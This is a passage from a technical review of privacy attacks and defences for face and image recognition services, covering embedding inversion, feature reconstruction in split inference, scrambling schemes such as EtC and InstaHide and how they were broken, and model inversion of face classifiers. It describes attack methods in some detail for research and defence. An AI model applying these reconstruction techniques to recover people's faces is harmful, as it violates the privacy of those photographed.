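A rebuilt face matches the photo that produced the embedding more easily than it matches other photos of the same person. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, measured both on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of 13,233 pictures from the web. At a threshold that wrongly accepts one stranger in a thousand, faces rebuilt by a recent attack, CLIP-FTI, matched the original photo 99% of the time and other photos of the person 63% of the time. An older and simpler attack, DSCasConv, matched other photos 98% of the time, the best of the five attacks compared, although its pictures are noticeably blurry and scored worst for how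 similar the eyes, nose and mouth look.

Older attacks work only on the recogniser they were trained on. Given embeddings from another recogniser, the four earlier attacks matched about 1% of faces, which is no better than chance at a threshold that accepts 1% of strangers. Shen and colleagues trained an attack on a combination of five recognisers of different mathematical types. On six recognisers not used in training, its reconstructions matched the original photo 35% to 47% of the time and other photos about 20% of the time. This matters most for a thief who steals a database without knowing which software made it. The provider knows its own software and can train an attack on it directly.

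The provider can already match an embedding against its gallery, but a reconstructed portrait has further uses. An employee could recognise a neighbour in it. The provider could also use it to search another company's database, whose vectors are incompatible with its own, or to impersonate the person shown. A service that deletes the photos and keeps the vectors, as Amazon's *IndexFaces* command does, may therefore retain more information than its customers realise, although neither team tested Amazon's vectors.

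Some systems transform embeddings before storing them. Han and colleagues attacked three such schemes, retraining their translation network on each. Against PolyProtect and SlerpFace, one of the four recognisers still accepted 50% and 79% of the rebuilt faces, respectively, but the other three accepted 15% or less. Against MLP-Hash, 55% to 82% were accepted, but everyone in that test shared the same secret setting, whereas the scheme is meant to give each user their own.

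Storing different parts of a vector on different servers does not solve the problem either. Faces rebuilt from less than 30% of a vector's values still passed one recogniser 32.5% of the time, though they had visible flaws.

### Deeper cuts and added noise

Encrypting the features before upload would prevent the provider from rebuilding the image, but it would take much more computation. Defences that need less computation leave the features readable and try to make them less informative, an approach called *feature obfuscation*. Most of these have no proven privacy guarantee, so their protection has been shown only against the attacks researchers have tried.

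The simplest defence is to cut the network deeper. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Split to Share*, using a diffusion attack on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. With a shallower cut, the attack reached an SSIM of 0.84. Moving the cut to after the network's fifth block of layers reduced this to 0.36, but the phone then had to do 4.4 billion arithmetic operations per picture, the kind of work split inference was supposed to spare it. A late cut is also not always safe, since DRAG succeeded at layer 12 of CLIP.

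Adding random noise to the features takes almost no computation. Shredder (2020) learns noise that reduces accuracy as little as possible. In Liu and colleagues' test, it lowered the structural similarity (SSIM) between original and rebuilt CelebA faces from 0.84 to 0.62, while accuracy at predicting facial attributes fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%. Much stronger noise lowered the SSIM to 0.16 but reduced accuracy further.

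He and colleagues suggest choosing noise that satisfies *differential privacy*, which formally limits how much a change in the input can alter the distribution of what the server receives. This guarantee holds against every attack, including ones not yet invented. They did not test the idea, and they warn that accuracy may drop as the noise grows. The tests of Shredder described here show only whether its noise withstood particular attacks.

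### Dropout, pruning and adversarial features

*Dropout* sets randomly chosen features to zero. *Pruning* removes features that the classifier doesn't need, in the hope that they would have helped an attacker rebuild the picture. *Adversarial training* pits the phone's layers against a simulated attacker, so that the server can still classify the picture from the features they produce but the attacker can't rebuild it well.

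Xia and colleagues tested these defences on FaceScrub against attackers that knew the phone's layers and had the training images. An undefended network identified the right person 86.7% of the time. The table shows the accuracy with each defence and the SSIM of the images an inverse network reconstructed. The last column adds their own method, conditional-entropy training, which changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

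| Defence | Accuracy | SSIM of rebuilt faces | SSIM with conditional-entropy training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 79.3% | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Pruning (PATROL) | 79.2% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Adversarial training (ResSFL) | 79.6% | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Noise (Noise_Nopeek) | 82.1% | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Noise with adversarial training (Noise_ARL) | 80.1% | 0.71 | 0.67 |

All of these defences lose between four and eight points of accuracy, and every score is far above 0.3, which He and colleagues took as the limit of recognisability. Xia and colleagues suspect that faces are hard to protect because a face's details are so closely linked to its owner's identity. The same defences reduce accuracy less on pictures of objects.

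A defence that stops one attack may fail against a slightly improved version. DISCO is a pruning method that blanks out selected channels, which are whole groups of features. At DISCO's strongest setting, the DRAG attack at first produced nothing useful, with a DINO score of 0.32. Lei and colleagues then noticed that blanked channels contain unusually small numbers. When they changed the attack to ignore those channels, the score rose to 0.76.

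NoPeek, which trains the phone's layers to leak less information about the input, did worse. DRAG scored 0.81 against NoPeek's strongest setting without any special adjustment.

Networks such as CLIP process a picture as a set of patches, called tokens, so another defense that takes little compute is for the phone to send the tokens in random order. *Position Matters* (2026) tests this defense, along with dropping and merging tokens, against a passive attacker who does not know the order. Lei and colleagues found that shuffling defeated the older search attacks and weakened their own. But each token still carries some information about its original position. A small classifier guessed the exact position 21% of the time and was off by 2.34 positions on average, and some rebuilt pictures kept the main features of the originals.

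DecoyFace tries to mislead the attacker instead. The phone adds cues of a different identity to the part of the features that reconstruction relies on.

### Conditional-entropy training and what its theorem covers

Xia and colleagues wanted a defence that does not depend on guessing the attacker. Their starting point is H(x|z), the *conditional entropy*, which measures how uncertain the photo x remains to somebody who has seen the features z. They prove that

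ξ ≥ (1 / 2πe) × exp(2H(x|z) / d)

where ξ is the smallest average squared error per pixel value that any attacker can achieve, and d is the number of pixel values.

The proof starts from the attacker's best guess, which is the average of all pictures compatible with the features. The remaining error is the spread of those pictures around that average. For a given spread, the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution has the largest possible entropy, so high entropy requires a large spread and therefore a large error. Each extra 0.35 units of entropy per pixel value doubles the minimum error.

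Nobody can compute H(x|z) directly for a real network. Xia and colleagues model the features as a mixture of Gaussian clusters plus Gaussian noise, and use this model to derive a lower bound on H(x|z). The bound rises when the clusters are tight compared with the noise, because the noise then hides the differences between pictures in the same cluster. They train the phone's layers to produce such clusters. On FaceScrub, this raised the average reconstruction error of an inverse network by 40% with classification accuracy essentially unchanged, and it added no work for the phone.

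Unlike the tests above, the theorem holds against every attacker, but it does not prove that a given service is safe. Calculating a numerical bound would require the entropy of all the pictures people might upload. Xia and colleagues cannot calculate this entropy, so they substitute a constant. The second bound also holds only if the features form Gaussian clusters.

Even an exact figure would only limit the average squared pixel error over many pictures. One photo could be rebuilt much more accurately than average, and the error could be mostly in the background. Xia and colleagues measured pixel error, SSIM and PSNR, but did not check whether a recogniser could still identify the people in the rebuilt faces.

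### Sharing features among several servers

PrivDFS, by Liu and colleagues, splits an image's features so that no single provider gets the full set. The phone runs one convolutional layer, blurs and mixes the result, adds noise, rearranges patches and splits the output into three shares. It sends each share to a different server, which computes a partial answer, and then combines the three answers. On CelebA pictures, the phone does around 47 million operations, about 1% of what the deep cut required. On a ten-class test, a server using only its own share classified correctly about 10% of the time, the same as chance, while the combined answer was right 92.5% of the time.

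The tests used a diffusion model as the attacker. On CelebA, an attacker that held one share and trained on a different collection of faces reached an SSIM of 0.13 and a PSNR of 8.9, compared with 0.84 and 19.7 for plain split inference. When three of six servers colluded, they did barely better than one. Accuracy fell by half a percentage point. When the attacker trained on faces from CelebA itself, the SSIM rose to 0.16, and adding adversarial training lowered it to 0.11.

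These figures are much better than those of the single-server defences, though the test again measured image similarity and not whether a recogniser could identify the person. Most of the protection seems to come from rearranging the patches. Without that step, the SSIM on small object pictures rose from 0.43 to 0.91.

The tests also assume that the attacker does not know the parameters of the phone's layers, but a provider that wrote the app would know them. To defend against an attacker with unlimited training pictures, Liu and colleagues give each user a secret key that changes how the phone mixes and rearranges the features. An attacker who trained on the right key rebuilt pictures with an SSIM of 0.77, but the same attack on a different key reached only 0.19. Adding keys lowered accuracy from 91% with two keys to 85% with sixteen.

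Liu and colleagues took the idea for PrivDFS from *secret sharing*, which splits a number into random-looking pieces that reveal nothing on their own. They say they aimed for light computation rather than that strict guarantee. A PrivDFS share is a damaged copy of the features, and how much of it an attacker can repair depends on the attacker's training data and whether the attacker has the key.

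## Does scrambling the image before upload protect it?

Feature obfuscation sends data computed from a photo. Another approach sends the photo itself, with its pixels rearranged according to a secret key. The upload looks like a jumble of coloured squares, but the provider can still classify it after training its classifier on pictures scrambled the same way. Researchers call this *perceptual encryption*, or *learnable image encryption* when a neural network is meant to learn from the scrambled images. Its appeal is speed, because the phone only rearranges numbers and the server runs ordinary software. However, it protects the photo much less than the word "encryption" suggests.

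### Making an EtC image

Hitoshi Kiya's group at Tokyo Metropolitan University has proposed many of these schemes and has also published several attacks on them. One of its schemes, *encryption-then-compression* (EtC), suits photo-sharing services, which recompress uploads, so the scrambled picture has to shrink well as a JPEG file. MaungMaung and Kiya (2023), in *Generative Model-Based Attack on Learnable Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, describe the colour version. The phone cuts the picture into square blocks of 8 × 8 or 16 × 16 pixels and takes four steps, each with its own key:

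1. Move the blocks to random new positions.
2. Rotate and mirror each block at random.
3. Turn each block into a negative with probability one half, replacing every pixel value p with 255 − p.
4. Put the red, green and blue values of each block into one of their six possible orders.

A 128 × 128 face crop has 64 blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, which allows more than 2⁷⁰⁰ different scramblings. That is too many to try, but the successful attacks on scrambled images exploit what the scrambling leaves unchanged instead of trying keys.

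### Why a network can still learn from it

EtC treats each block as a unit, so neighbouring pixels inside a block stay next to each other. A row of values 10, 12, 15 might become 240, 243, 245 after mirroring and the negative step, which preserves the small differences between them. The soft shading of a cheek and the edges in the image therefore survive within each block. JPEG compression relies on this similarity between neighbours, and a network can learn from the same textures and colours.

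For some simpler classifiers, scrambling changes nothing at all. Kawamura, Kinoshita and colleagues (2020), in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Scheme Using EtC Images*, showed that if all pictures use the same key, the distance between any two of them is the same before and after scrambling. Moving the pixels doesn't change the sum of their squared differences, and the negative step cancels out:

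(255 − p) − (255 − q) = −(p − q)

A support vector machine is a classifier that can work entirely from such distances, so it gives the same answers on scrambled pictures as on the originals. Kawamura and colleagues confirmed this on 2,432 frontal photographs of 38 people. They also tried random forests, which combine many decision trees. At the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, the error rate in one setting was 10.6% on scrambled faces and 10.4% on the originals.

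The same property lets the provider match uploads of the same person without the key, about as well as it could with the original photos. It may not know what the brother looks like, but it can tell that he appears in both Tuesday's picture and Friday's.

A shared key is also risky because every customer's phone holds the key that unscrambles everybody else's pictures. When Kawamura and colleagues gave each person a different key, the error rate of one classifier fell from 2.2% to 0.07%. But separate keys create a different risk, because the classifier was now partly recognising each person's key, which marks all of that person's uploads as theirs.

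### The difference from standard encryption

The output of standard encryption must look random whatever the input is. In the usual test, an attacker chooses two pictures, receives the encryption of one and has to say which was encrypted. Even if the attacker can have other pictures of its choice encrypted, it must do at most negligibly better than guessing.

EtC fails this test when the two images are a photo and a plain black square. Every block of the scrambled square is either all 0 or all 255, while the scrambled photo still has texture. A fixed key is another weakness, because the same photo always produces the same output. In *Attacks on Image Encryption Schemes for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks*, Chang and Case (2020) point out that no scheme with this property can pass the test. They also quote Tanaka, who proposed an early learnable scheme in 2018, as conceding that "scrambled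 images are not exactly encrypted".

This weakness is hard to fix while keeping the images classifiable. If scrambled images looked random whatever the input, no network could classify them better than chance. Any accuracy above chance is therefore evidence that the scrambled images leak information about the originals. Homomorphic encryption avoids this conflict between privacy and accuracy because the server's answer stays encrypted too.

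### Unscrambling the pictures

Tanaka's scheme shuffles the colour values inside small blocks, using the same shuffle in every block. Chang and Case broke it by having specially designed images encrypted and working out the shuffle from the results. An honest-but-curious provider can't normally choose what its customers encrypt, so a *ciphertext-only* attack, which needs only the scrambled images, matters more here.

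A 2019 scheme from Kiya's group leaves every pixel in place but randomly inverts its three colour values and changes their order. It can use a new key for every picture. One attack on the scheme replaces every value below 128 with 255 minus that value. For example, if two neighbouring pixels have the values 60 and 62 and the scheme inverts only the second, they become 60 and 193. The attack turns these into 195 and 193, so the neighbours are close again. Across a whole picture, this produces a sketch with visible outlines.

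A refined version tries all 48 combinations of inversion and colour order for each pixel and keeps the one closest to a neighbour it has already decoded. This sometimes recovered part of the original colouring. Chang and Case gave no success rate, but the objects are recognisable in the few examples they showed.

EtC images resist that trick better because the blocks have moved. An attacker can instead try to reassemble the blocks like a jigsaw puzzle by matching their edges. According to MaungMaung and Kiya, this gets difficult when the blocks are small and numerous, when there is less colour information, or when JPEG compression has damaged the edges.

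Another kind of attack trains a network to undo the scrambling, much like the inverse networks used against features. An attacker who knows the scheme but not the key scrambles public images with their own keys, then trains the network on the pairs of original and scrambled images. *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025), a survey, describes one such network, SIA-GAN, and notes that block shuffling hindered it.

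MaungMaung and Kiya therefore aimed only to generate a plausible face with the same visible traits as the hidden one. They found that the key hardly matters for this. Two versions of a picture scrambled with different keys often had a CLIP similarity above 0.9. They trained two attacks on 28,000 celebrity portraits, one based on a face generator and the other on a diffusion model. Given EtC images, the attacks produced faces that shared the original's skin colour, gender, beard or glasses.

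MaungMaung and Kiya also ran a classifier for 40 facial attributes on 19,962 faces. It was right 91.7% of the time on the originals and 80.5% on the faces from the diffusion attack. The 80.5% is less impressive than it looks, since traits such as baldness are rare and always answering "no" would also score well, but they report no such baseline. Their results show that EtC leaks a rough description of a person, but not that it leaks an identity, because they did not test whether a face recogniser would match the rebuilt faces to the right people. On an extended version of Tanaka's scheme, which shuffles blocks and also destroys most of the detail inside them, one attack produced only an average face.

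### Schemes for vision transformers

Newer schemes use the *vision transformer*, a patch-based network like CLIP. It multiplies each patch by the same matrix and adds numbers that mark the patch's position. This structure suits block scrambling, in which the phone shuffles the blocks and the pixels within them. If the blocks coincide with the patches and the pixels in every block are shuffled the same way, rearranging the matrix's columns exactly cancels the pixel shuffle, and reordering the position numbers cancels the block shuffle.

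However, the adapted matrix can reveal the key. If it came from a published model, a provider with both versions could recover the pixel shuffle by matching their columns, unless later training had changed the matrix a great deal.

An attacker can exploit the same regularity that helps the transformer. *A Jigsaw Puzzle Solver-based Attack* (Chuman and Kiya, 2022) describes an attack on a scheme that shuffles blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, splits each into four smaller squares and shuffles the pixels identically in all the small squares. The four small squares of a block stay together, so pixels that were neighbours across the line between two squares should have nearly the same colour. For each pair of shuffled positions, the attack adds up the colour differences across all the blocks and picks the positions that fit best as corners and edges. It then fills in the interior and gives the restored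 blocks to an ordinary puzzle solver.

On 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles, the structural similarity between the restored and original pictures was 0.97, compared with 0.35 for the puzzle solver alone. The pictures were easy to restore because Chuman and Kiya had enlarged them from 32 to 224 pixels a side, which makes neighbouring pixels almost identical. Sharp photographs would probably be harder to restore.

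Work in 2025 and 2026 has extended what a provider can do with scrambled pictures. In *A Privacy-Preserving Semantic-Segmentation Method Using Domain-Adaptation Technique* (2025), Sueyoshi, Nishikawa and Kiya adapted a transformer to *segmentation*, which means labelling every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. In *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models* (2026), they turned to finding objects in a picture. Both papers report almost the same accuracy as without scrambling. *Effective Fine-Tuning of Vision Transformers with Low-Rank Adaptation for Privacy-Preserving Image Classification* (2025) reports that MeLo, a method that saves computation by retraining only a small add-on to a transformer, doesn't work well on scrambled pictures, and proposes a replacement.

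An independent evaluation is less encouraging about fixed keys. In *Beyond Classification*, Ranke, Hübner and colleagues (2026) trained networks from scratch on pictures altered by EtC, Tanaka's scheme, its extended version and several simpler transformations. On a task with 15 animal species, accuracy was 87% on the original pictures and, for every transformation, well above the 6.7% expected from guessing. They also cut the altered pictures into pieces and trained a network to reassemble them. The network could do this for several keyed schemes, but its accuracy fell towards chance when the test pictures used a different key from the training pictures. It had evidently learned patterns that the key leaves in every picture. This doesn't unscramble a photo by itself, but Ranke and colleagues read it as a sign of leakage. They also warn that common measures of image change, such as PSNR and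 LPIPS, don't establish that an image resists reconstruction.

### InstaHide

The best-known attempt to hide pictures without a fixed key is InstaHide, which Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, designed for training. Their example is a group of hospitals that want to train a network together without showing each other their patients' data. InstaHide blends each private picture with others and then randomly flips the signs of the pixels:

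x̃ = σ ∘ (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃p₁ + … + λₖpₖ₋₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are private pictures, the p's are public pictures from a large collection, and the weights λ are random and add up to 1. Pixel values are centred on zero. The mask σ contains a random +1 or −1 for each pixel, and ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel. InstaHide blends the labels with the same weights. It makes fresh random choices for each encoding, so the same photo is encoded differently each time.

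Huang and colleagues wanted a lightweight method that made training pictures hard to recover, and did not claim it was as strong as standard encryption. They argued that an attacker would have to search through an enormous number of combinations of public pictures. By default, InstaHide also encodes queries, and the service averages its predictions over about ten encodings of the same picture. Huang and colleagues published a challenge of 5,000 encodings made from 100 private pictures, each blending six pictures.

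Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered all 100 original images in under an hour. They first took the absolute value of every pixel, which removed the random signs from the blended images.

Next they trained a network on their own pictures to judge whether two encodings share a source picture, and it was right 91% of the time. They ran it on every pair of encodings in the challenge and sorted the encodings into 100 groups, one for each private picture. A second network compared each encoding with four members of a group at once, which raised the accuracy to 96%. An assignment algorithm then matched every encoding to exactly two private pictures.

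The blended labels revealed most of the weights λ, because a label that is 30% "cat" and 20% "dog" shows how much of each private picture went in. Carlini and colleagues had 5,000 equations for 100 unknown pictures. They treated the public pictures as random noise and searched for the private pictures that left the least noise unexplained. The results were nearly identical to the originals, which the team obtained for comparison through a separate flaw, a predictable random number generator in InstaHide's code.

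Blending in more public pictures doesn't help, because their average gets closer to the random noise that the attack assumes. Releasing only one encoding of each picture helps somewhat. Carlini and colleagues tested that case with an attacker who has the collection of public pictures. They trained a network to guess the missing signs, then looked for the public pictures most similar to the blend and subtracted them. With four pictures per blend, they identified all three public pictures in 69 of 100 cases. When the network guessed the signs well, the remaining private picture was almost perfect. This test is more relevant to someone who sends a single photo, and even there the protection fails most of the time if the provider knows the public collection.

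### Why a useful encoding leaks

Carlini and colleagues also asked whether a better encoding could succeed where InstaHide failed. An *instance encoding* transforms each picture so that an ordinary learning algorithm can use the result. They argue that anything the provider can predict from an encoding is also a clue to which picture it came from.

Suppose the provider can guess unrelated yes-or-no facts from an encoded face, such as whether the person has a beard, and is right 60% of the time on each. If two people differ on 50 of these facts and the errors are independent, a majority vote over those 50 weak guesses picks the right person of the two about 92% of the time.

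Their theorem does not need independent errors. It says that an attacker can distinguish the encodings of two random pictures with an advantage of at least

0.99 − ε / γ

where an advantage of 0 means guessing and 1 means never being wrong. The error rate of the predictions on encoded pictures is ε, and γ approaches one half as the number of unrelated facts grows. With an error rate of 10% and many facts, the advantage is at least about 0.79. By this reasoning, a scrambling scheme that also supports segmentation and object detection gives the provider more clues than one that supports only classification.

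The theorem concerns telling pictures apart, which is easier than rebuilding them, so an encoding could fail this test and still hide the face. It also assumes that one encoding serves many tasks. For a single task, Carlini and colleagues prove that either the provider can distinguish encodings or someone can extract an almost perfect classifier from the encoding and learning procedure. In the extreme case, the phone classifies the picture itself and sends only the label, which hides everything else about the picture but makes the provider's classifier unnecessary.

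### Letting the phone decide the answer first

*Recoverable Privacy-Preserving Image Classification through Noise-like Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that comes close to that extreme case. The phone first runs the cloud's own classifier on the photo to get its label. It then generates random noise from a secret key and adjusts the noise until the classifier gives it the same label. The adjusted noise is an *adversarial example*, a picture altered to produce a chosen answer, but it still looks like noise. Finally, the phone mixes in features of the photo, with the noise making up 80% of the result.

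The cloud runs its normal classifier on the upload and gets the label the phone chose. Accuracy didn't drop in the tests, as expected, since the phone had already computed the answer. The cloud's classification is useful mainly for sorting stored files. The paper gives the example of a government office that keeps encrypted driving licences in the cloud. Someone with the key can recover the original image, and recovered face images had an average PSNR of 48 decibels, which means almost no visible loss.

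Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested the scheme against an honest-but-curious cloud that has the classifier and a stock of past uploads. They trained a generator to produce realistic faces that the classifier puts in the same class as a given upload. The generator produced nothing recognisable for 500 scrambled faces. An attacker who had 500 uploads and the matching originals also failed.

These tests are fairly weak evidence. The researchers designed the attacks on their own scheme and judged the results by eye rather than with a face recogniser. They also did not try MaungMaung and Kiya's attack, which runs the encoder on public faces with random keys to generate as many training pairs as the attacker wants.

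The scheme reveals the label to the cloud by design, even if no attack reconstructs a face. In the face experiments, the classifier sorted pictures into 8,631 classes, one for each person in the collection, so the cloud learned who was in the photo without seeing the face.

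## What do the model's parameters reveal about the people it was trained on?

A provider may hold a photo only briefly, but it keeps the model's parameters for as long as it runs the service. If the parameters contain traces of the people in the training pictures, the provider can search for those traces at any time.

A provider that trained a classifier on pictures it collected learns nothing new from the parameters, unless it has since deleted the pictures. The parameters are new information when a customer trains a classifier on photos of its own staff and uploads it to a hosting service, or when people hand over networks trained on their own faces, as PrivEdge's users do. Shamsabadi and colleagues warn that sending parameters in readable form would reveal private information, so PrivEdge secret-shares them between two servers.

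### Running a classifier backwards

*Model inversion* uses a trained model to recover what the training images of a class looked like. *Information Sifting Funnel* (Liu, 2025) contrasts it with attacks on split inference, which rebuild the picture that a user's device has just processed.

The attacker chooses a class, say "employee 17". It then runs the same kind of search that rebuilds a photo from its features, starting from a blank picture and adjusting the pixels step by step. Here there are no features to match, so each step raises the classifier's confidence for employee 17 instead. The attacker is looking for

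x* = argmaxₓ p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the classifier's confidence that picture x belongs to class y.

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, tested these attacks on 400 black-and-white photographs of 40 people. They trained three classifiers on seven pictures of each person. The simplest, softmax regression, has no hidden layers and one weight per pixel for each person. They rebuilt a face for each of the 40 names and showed the faces to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The workers had to pick the person out of a line-up of five photographs or say that the person was not there.

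With faces rebuilt from the softmax classifier, the workers were right 75% of the time overall. When the person was in the line-up, they picked the right photograph up to 87% of the time. Guessing among the six possible answers would succeed less than 20% of the time. The most reliable workers came close to 95%. Faces rebuilt from the two deeper networks were blurrier, and workers were right less often with them, though still at least twice as often as by guessing.

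The softmax result comes from how the model is trained. Starting from zero weights, training builds each person's list of weights by adding multiples of that person's pictures and subtracting multiples of everyone else's. The list is therefore already a crude portrait when laid out as an image. The attack needed fewer than six steps on average to make the face clearer, which took 1.4 seconds.

Fredrikson and colleagues studied attacks by dishonest clients and left out malicious providers. A client who can only send queries has to estimate each pixel's effect by trial, which takes about 20,000 queries per step. They calculated that this would take 50 to 80 days per face on the deeper networks, while an attacker with the parameters needed at most 21 minutes. They also found that rounding the reported confidences greatly weakened the attack, but this doesn't protect against a provider, which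 can compute the exact values itself.

### Adding a face generator

Searching pixel by pixel works badly on deep networks, because many pictures that look like noise also score highly. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) restricts the search to realistic faces. In the first of the attack's two stages, the attacker trains a *generator*, G, which turns a short list of random numbers, z, into a face, and a *discriminator*, D, which tells generated faces from real ones. The attacker trains the two networks against each other, so both improve. This stage uses only public pictures, which need not show anyone in the private training set.

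In the second stage, the attacker searches for the z that minimises

−D(G(z)) − λ log p(y | G(z))

The first term keeps the face realistic, and the second raises the classifier's confidence that it shows person y. The generator supplies the features all faces share, so the classifier only has to supply those that distinguish person y's face. Zhang, Jia and colleagues report that their attack on a leading face classifier improved identification accuracy by about 75% over earlier work.

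Later attacks kept this design. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* reported that the previous best attack was 45% accurate, and attributed this to how the attack was designed rather than to a lack of private information in the networks. Among other changes, it used the target classifier while training the generator. The standard attack today, PPA, starts from a published generator of high-resolution faces. It samples many random faces, keeps those that the classifier scores highest for the target, improves them step by step, and selects the ones whose scores stay high when it crops or distorts the picture.

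### Current attacks on face classifiers

Researchers usually measure *attack accuracy*, the share of rebuilt faces for which the target is the top prediction of a separate classifier trained on the same private people. One of the strongest recent results by this measure is in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026). They attacked a 152-layer network trained to recognise the 530 celebrities in FaceScrub, using all its parameters and a generator trained on FFHQ, which shares no people with FaceScrub. The standard PPA attack reached 82.3%. Changing the formula that the attack's search optimises and making its steps ten times larger raised accuracy to 96.9%. The same changes raised accuracy from 45.9% to 69.5% on a classifier for 1,000 people from CelebA.

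A provider that hosts a customer's model is in exactly this position, since it has the parameters and can download the generator. The customer could change how it trains the model to make inversion harder. Smith and colleagues tested several such methods on FaceScrub:

| Training method | Accuracy on real photos | Standard attack | Strongest adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
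| Negative label smoothing, which makes the classifier overconfident | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Trap-MID, which plants a false pattern for the attack to find | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| Mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% |
| Anti-adversarial training, which favours patterns people can't see | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Most of the apparent protection disappeared once the attacker changed settings. Only anti-adversarial training held up, but it teaches the classifier to rely on faint pixel patterns with no visible meaning, so tiny changes to a photo can make it give the wrong name.

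*Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains why some of the other defences seem to work. The search begins with a stranger's face and follows the rising confidence towards the target. Three defences, including negative label smoothing, make the classifier highly confident even on strangers, so the search reaches high confidence early and stops at the wrong face. Average confidence on unknown people rose from 0.42 without a defence to between 0.60 and 0.90. Dividing one model's internal scores by a constant, which a provider could do itself, softened the model's outputs and raised attack accuracy from below 30% to 84%.

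Overconfidence would also be a problem in a photo filter, which would block pictures of strangers by mistaking them for a registered user. Zhang, Lan and colleagues recommend a strong form of Mixup, which lowered attack accuracy on FaceScrub from 85.9% to 10.9% without raising confidence on strangers. They used standard attacks, though, and Smith and colleagues' adapted attack got past a milder form of Mixup, so an adapted attack may do better than 10.9%.

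### Does the rebuilt face show the right person?

A classifier used to judge rebuilt faces can make the same mistakes as the classifier under attack. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found that many faces counted as successes did not resemble the target. They showed each rebuilt face to Gemini 2.0, Google's general-purpose model, beside four real photographs of the target and asked whether it was the same person. On real photographs, Gemini answered yes for 94% of matching pairs and 4% of mismatched ones.

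For one FaceScrub classifier, 91.4% of the faces rebuilt by PPA counted as successes under the usual judge, but only 28.4% did under Gemini. In another test, the attacker used a generator trained on faces from artworks, and the success rate was 72.5% under the usual judge and 1.6% under Gemini. Across 27 attack set-ups, the rate under Gemini never reached 80%. Ho and colleagues conclude that many rebuilt faces work like adversarial examples, because they contain patterns that fool any classifier trained on the same people.

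The results also depend on the public pictures, and were best when these came from the same collection as the private ones. By Gemini's count, one attack on a CelebA classifier succeeded 79.9% of the time with a generator trained on other CelebA pictures, and 55.3% of the time with one trained on FFHQ. A real attacker may not have public pictures that match the private ones so closely.

Smith and colleagues also rescored their pictures with a second judge trained to rely on visible features. For the undefended FaceScrub model, the standard attack's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 46.3%. The adapted attack's 96.9% therefore probably overstates how often a person would recognise the face. Even at 28%, more than one rebuilt face in four would show the right person, which would be a serious leak for a company that uploaded a classifier of its staff.

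### One class per person, one network per person

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* that inversion produces a typical member of a class, which usually isn't an actual training picture. For a class called "animal", the result is a generic animal and harms nobody, but when each class holds one person, it is a portrait of that person.

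In a related result, Zhang, Jia and colleagues measure how much a picture helps a model predict the right label, as the average gain in the natural logarithm of the label's probability. They prove that if one model has a higher gain than another for every label, an ideal attacker can infer the distribution of the private pictures at least as well from the first model. Without the picture, a classifier of 530 people has a 1/530 chance of guessing the right person. If the picture raises this to 0.9, the gain is ln(0.9 × 530), or about 6.2. For a choice between animals and vehicles, raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a gain of only about 0.6. A good face classifier must therefore contain a lot of information about its people's faces.

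The information in a model's parameters may not be visible to a human. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, showed that memorising pictures and exposing faces are separate matters. They gave the training pictures random labels, so that a network could only learn them by heart. The network reached 99.6% accuracy, yet inversion recovered nothing useful. They also trained networks that never saw more than 97% of each picture's pixels, and inversion worked about as well as usual. The attack depends on visible features that the pictures of a class share, and the generator can fill in the rest.

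In PrivEdge, each user trains a separate network on only their own pictures. The network is an *autoencoder*, which compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers and then reconstructs the picture from them. Training mainly reduces the squared difference between the original picture and the reconstruction.

If an autoencoder could pass no numbers through its middle layer, it would have to output the same picture every time. Under squared error, the best choice would be the average of the training pictures, so the parameters would contain an average portrait of the user. A real autoencoder passes some numbers through, and it can use them for whatever changes from one photo to the next, such as pose, lighting and expression. The person's features stay the same in every photo, so the network can store them in its parameters.

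A provider that can read the model's parameters could feed arbitrary numbers into the half of the network that generates images and look at the faces it produces. It could also run other people's uploads through the network and see which ones it reconstructs well, using the model meant to protect the user to find pictures of them. How recognisable the generated faces would be depends on the number of training photos and the size of the middle layer.

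### Recovering the exact training pictures

Haim and colleagues went further than typical members and recovered actual training pictures from parameters alone, without a generator or any public data. They relied on a theorem about certain networks that sort pictures into two classes. If training continues long after the network gets every picture right, the parameters θ approach a direction that satisfies

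θ = λ₁y₁∇Φ(θ; x₁) + … + λₙyₙ∇Φ(θ; xₙ)

Here Φ is the network's output, xᵢ is a training picture, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1) and λᵢ is a non-negative weight. The gradient, written ∇, measures how the output on that picture changes with each parameter. For a classifier without hidden layers, the gradient is the picture itself, so the parameters are a weighted sum of training pictures, much like the portraits in the softmax weights.

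The attacker knows the parameters θ and solves for the pictures. It starts with random candidates, at least twice as many as there were training pictures, and adjusts them and their weights until the sum reproduces θ. Haim and colleagues tried this on a network trained on 500 small colour pictures of animals and vehicles. The network has about 4.1 million parameters and the pictures contain about 1.5 million pixel values, so there are more equations than unknowns. They show 45 rebuilt pictures that closely match training pictures, and they also rebuilt handwritten digits.

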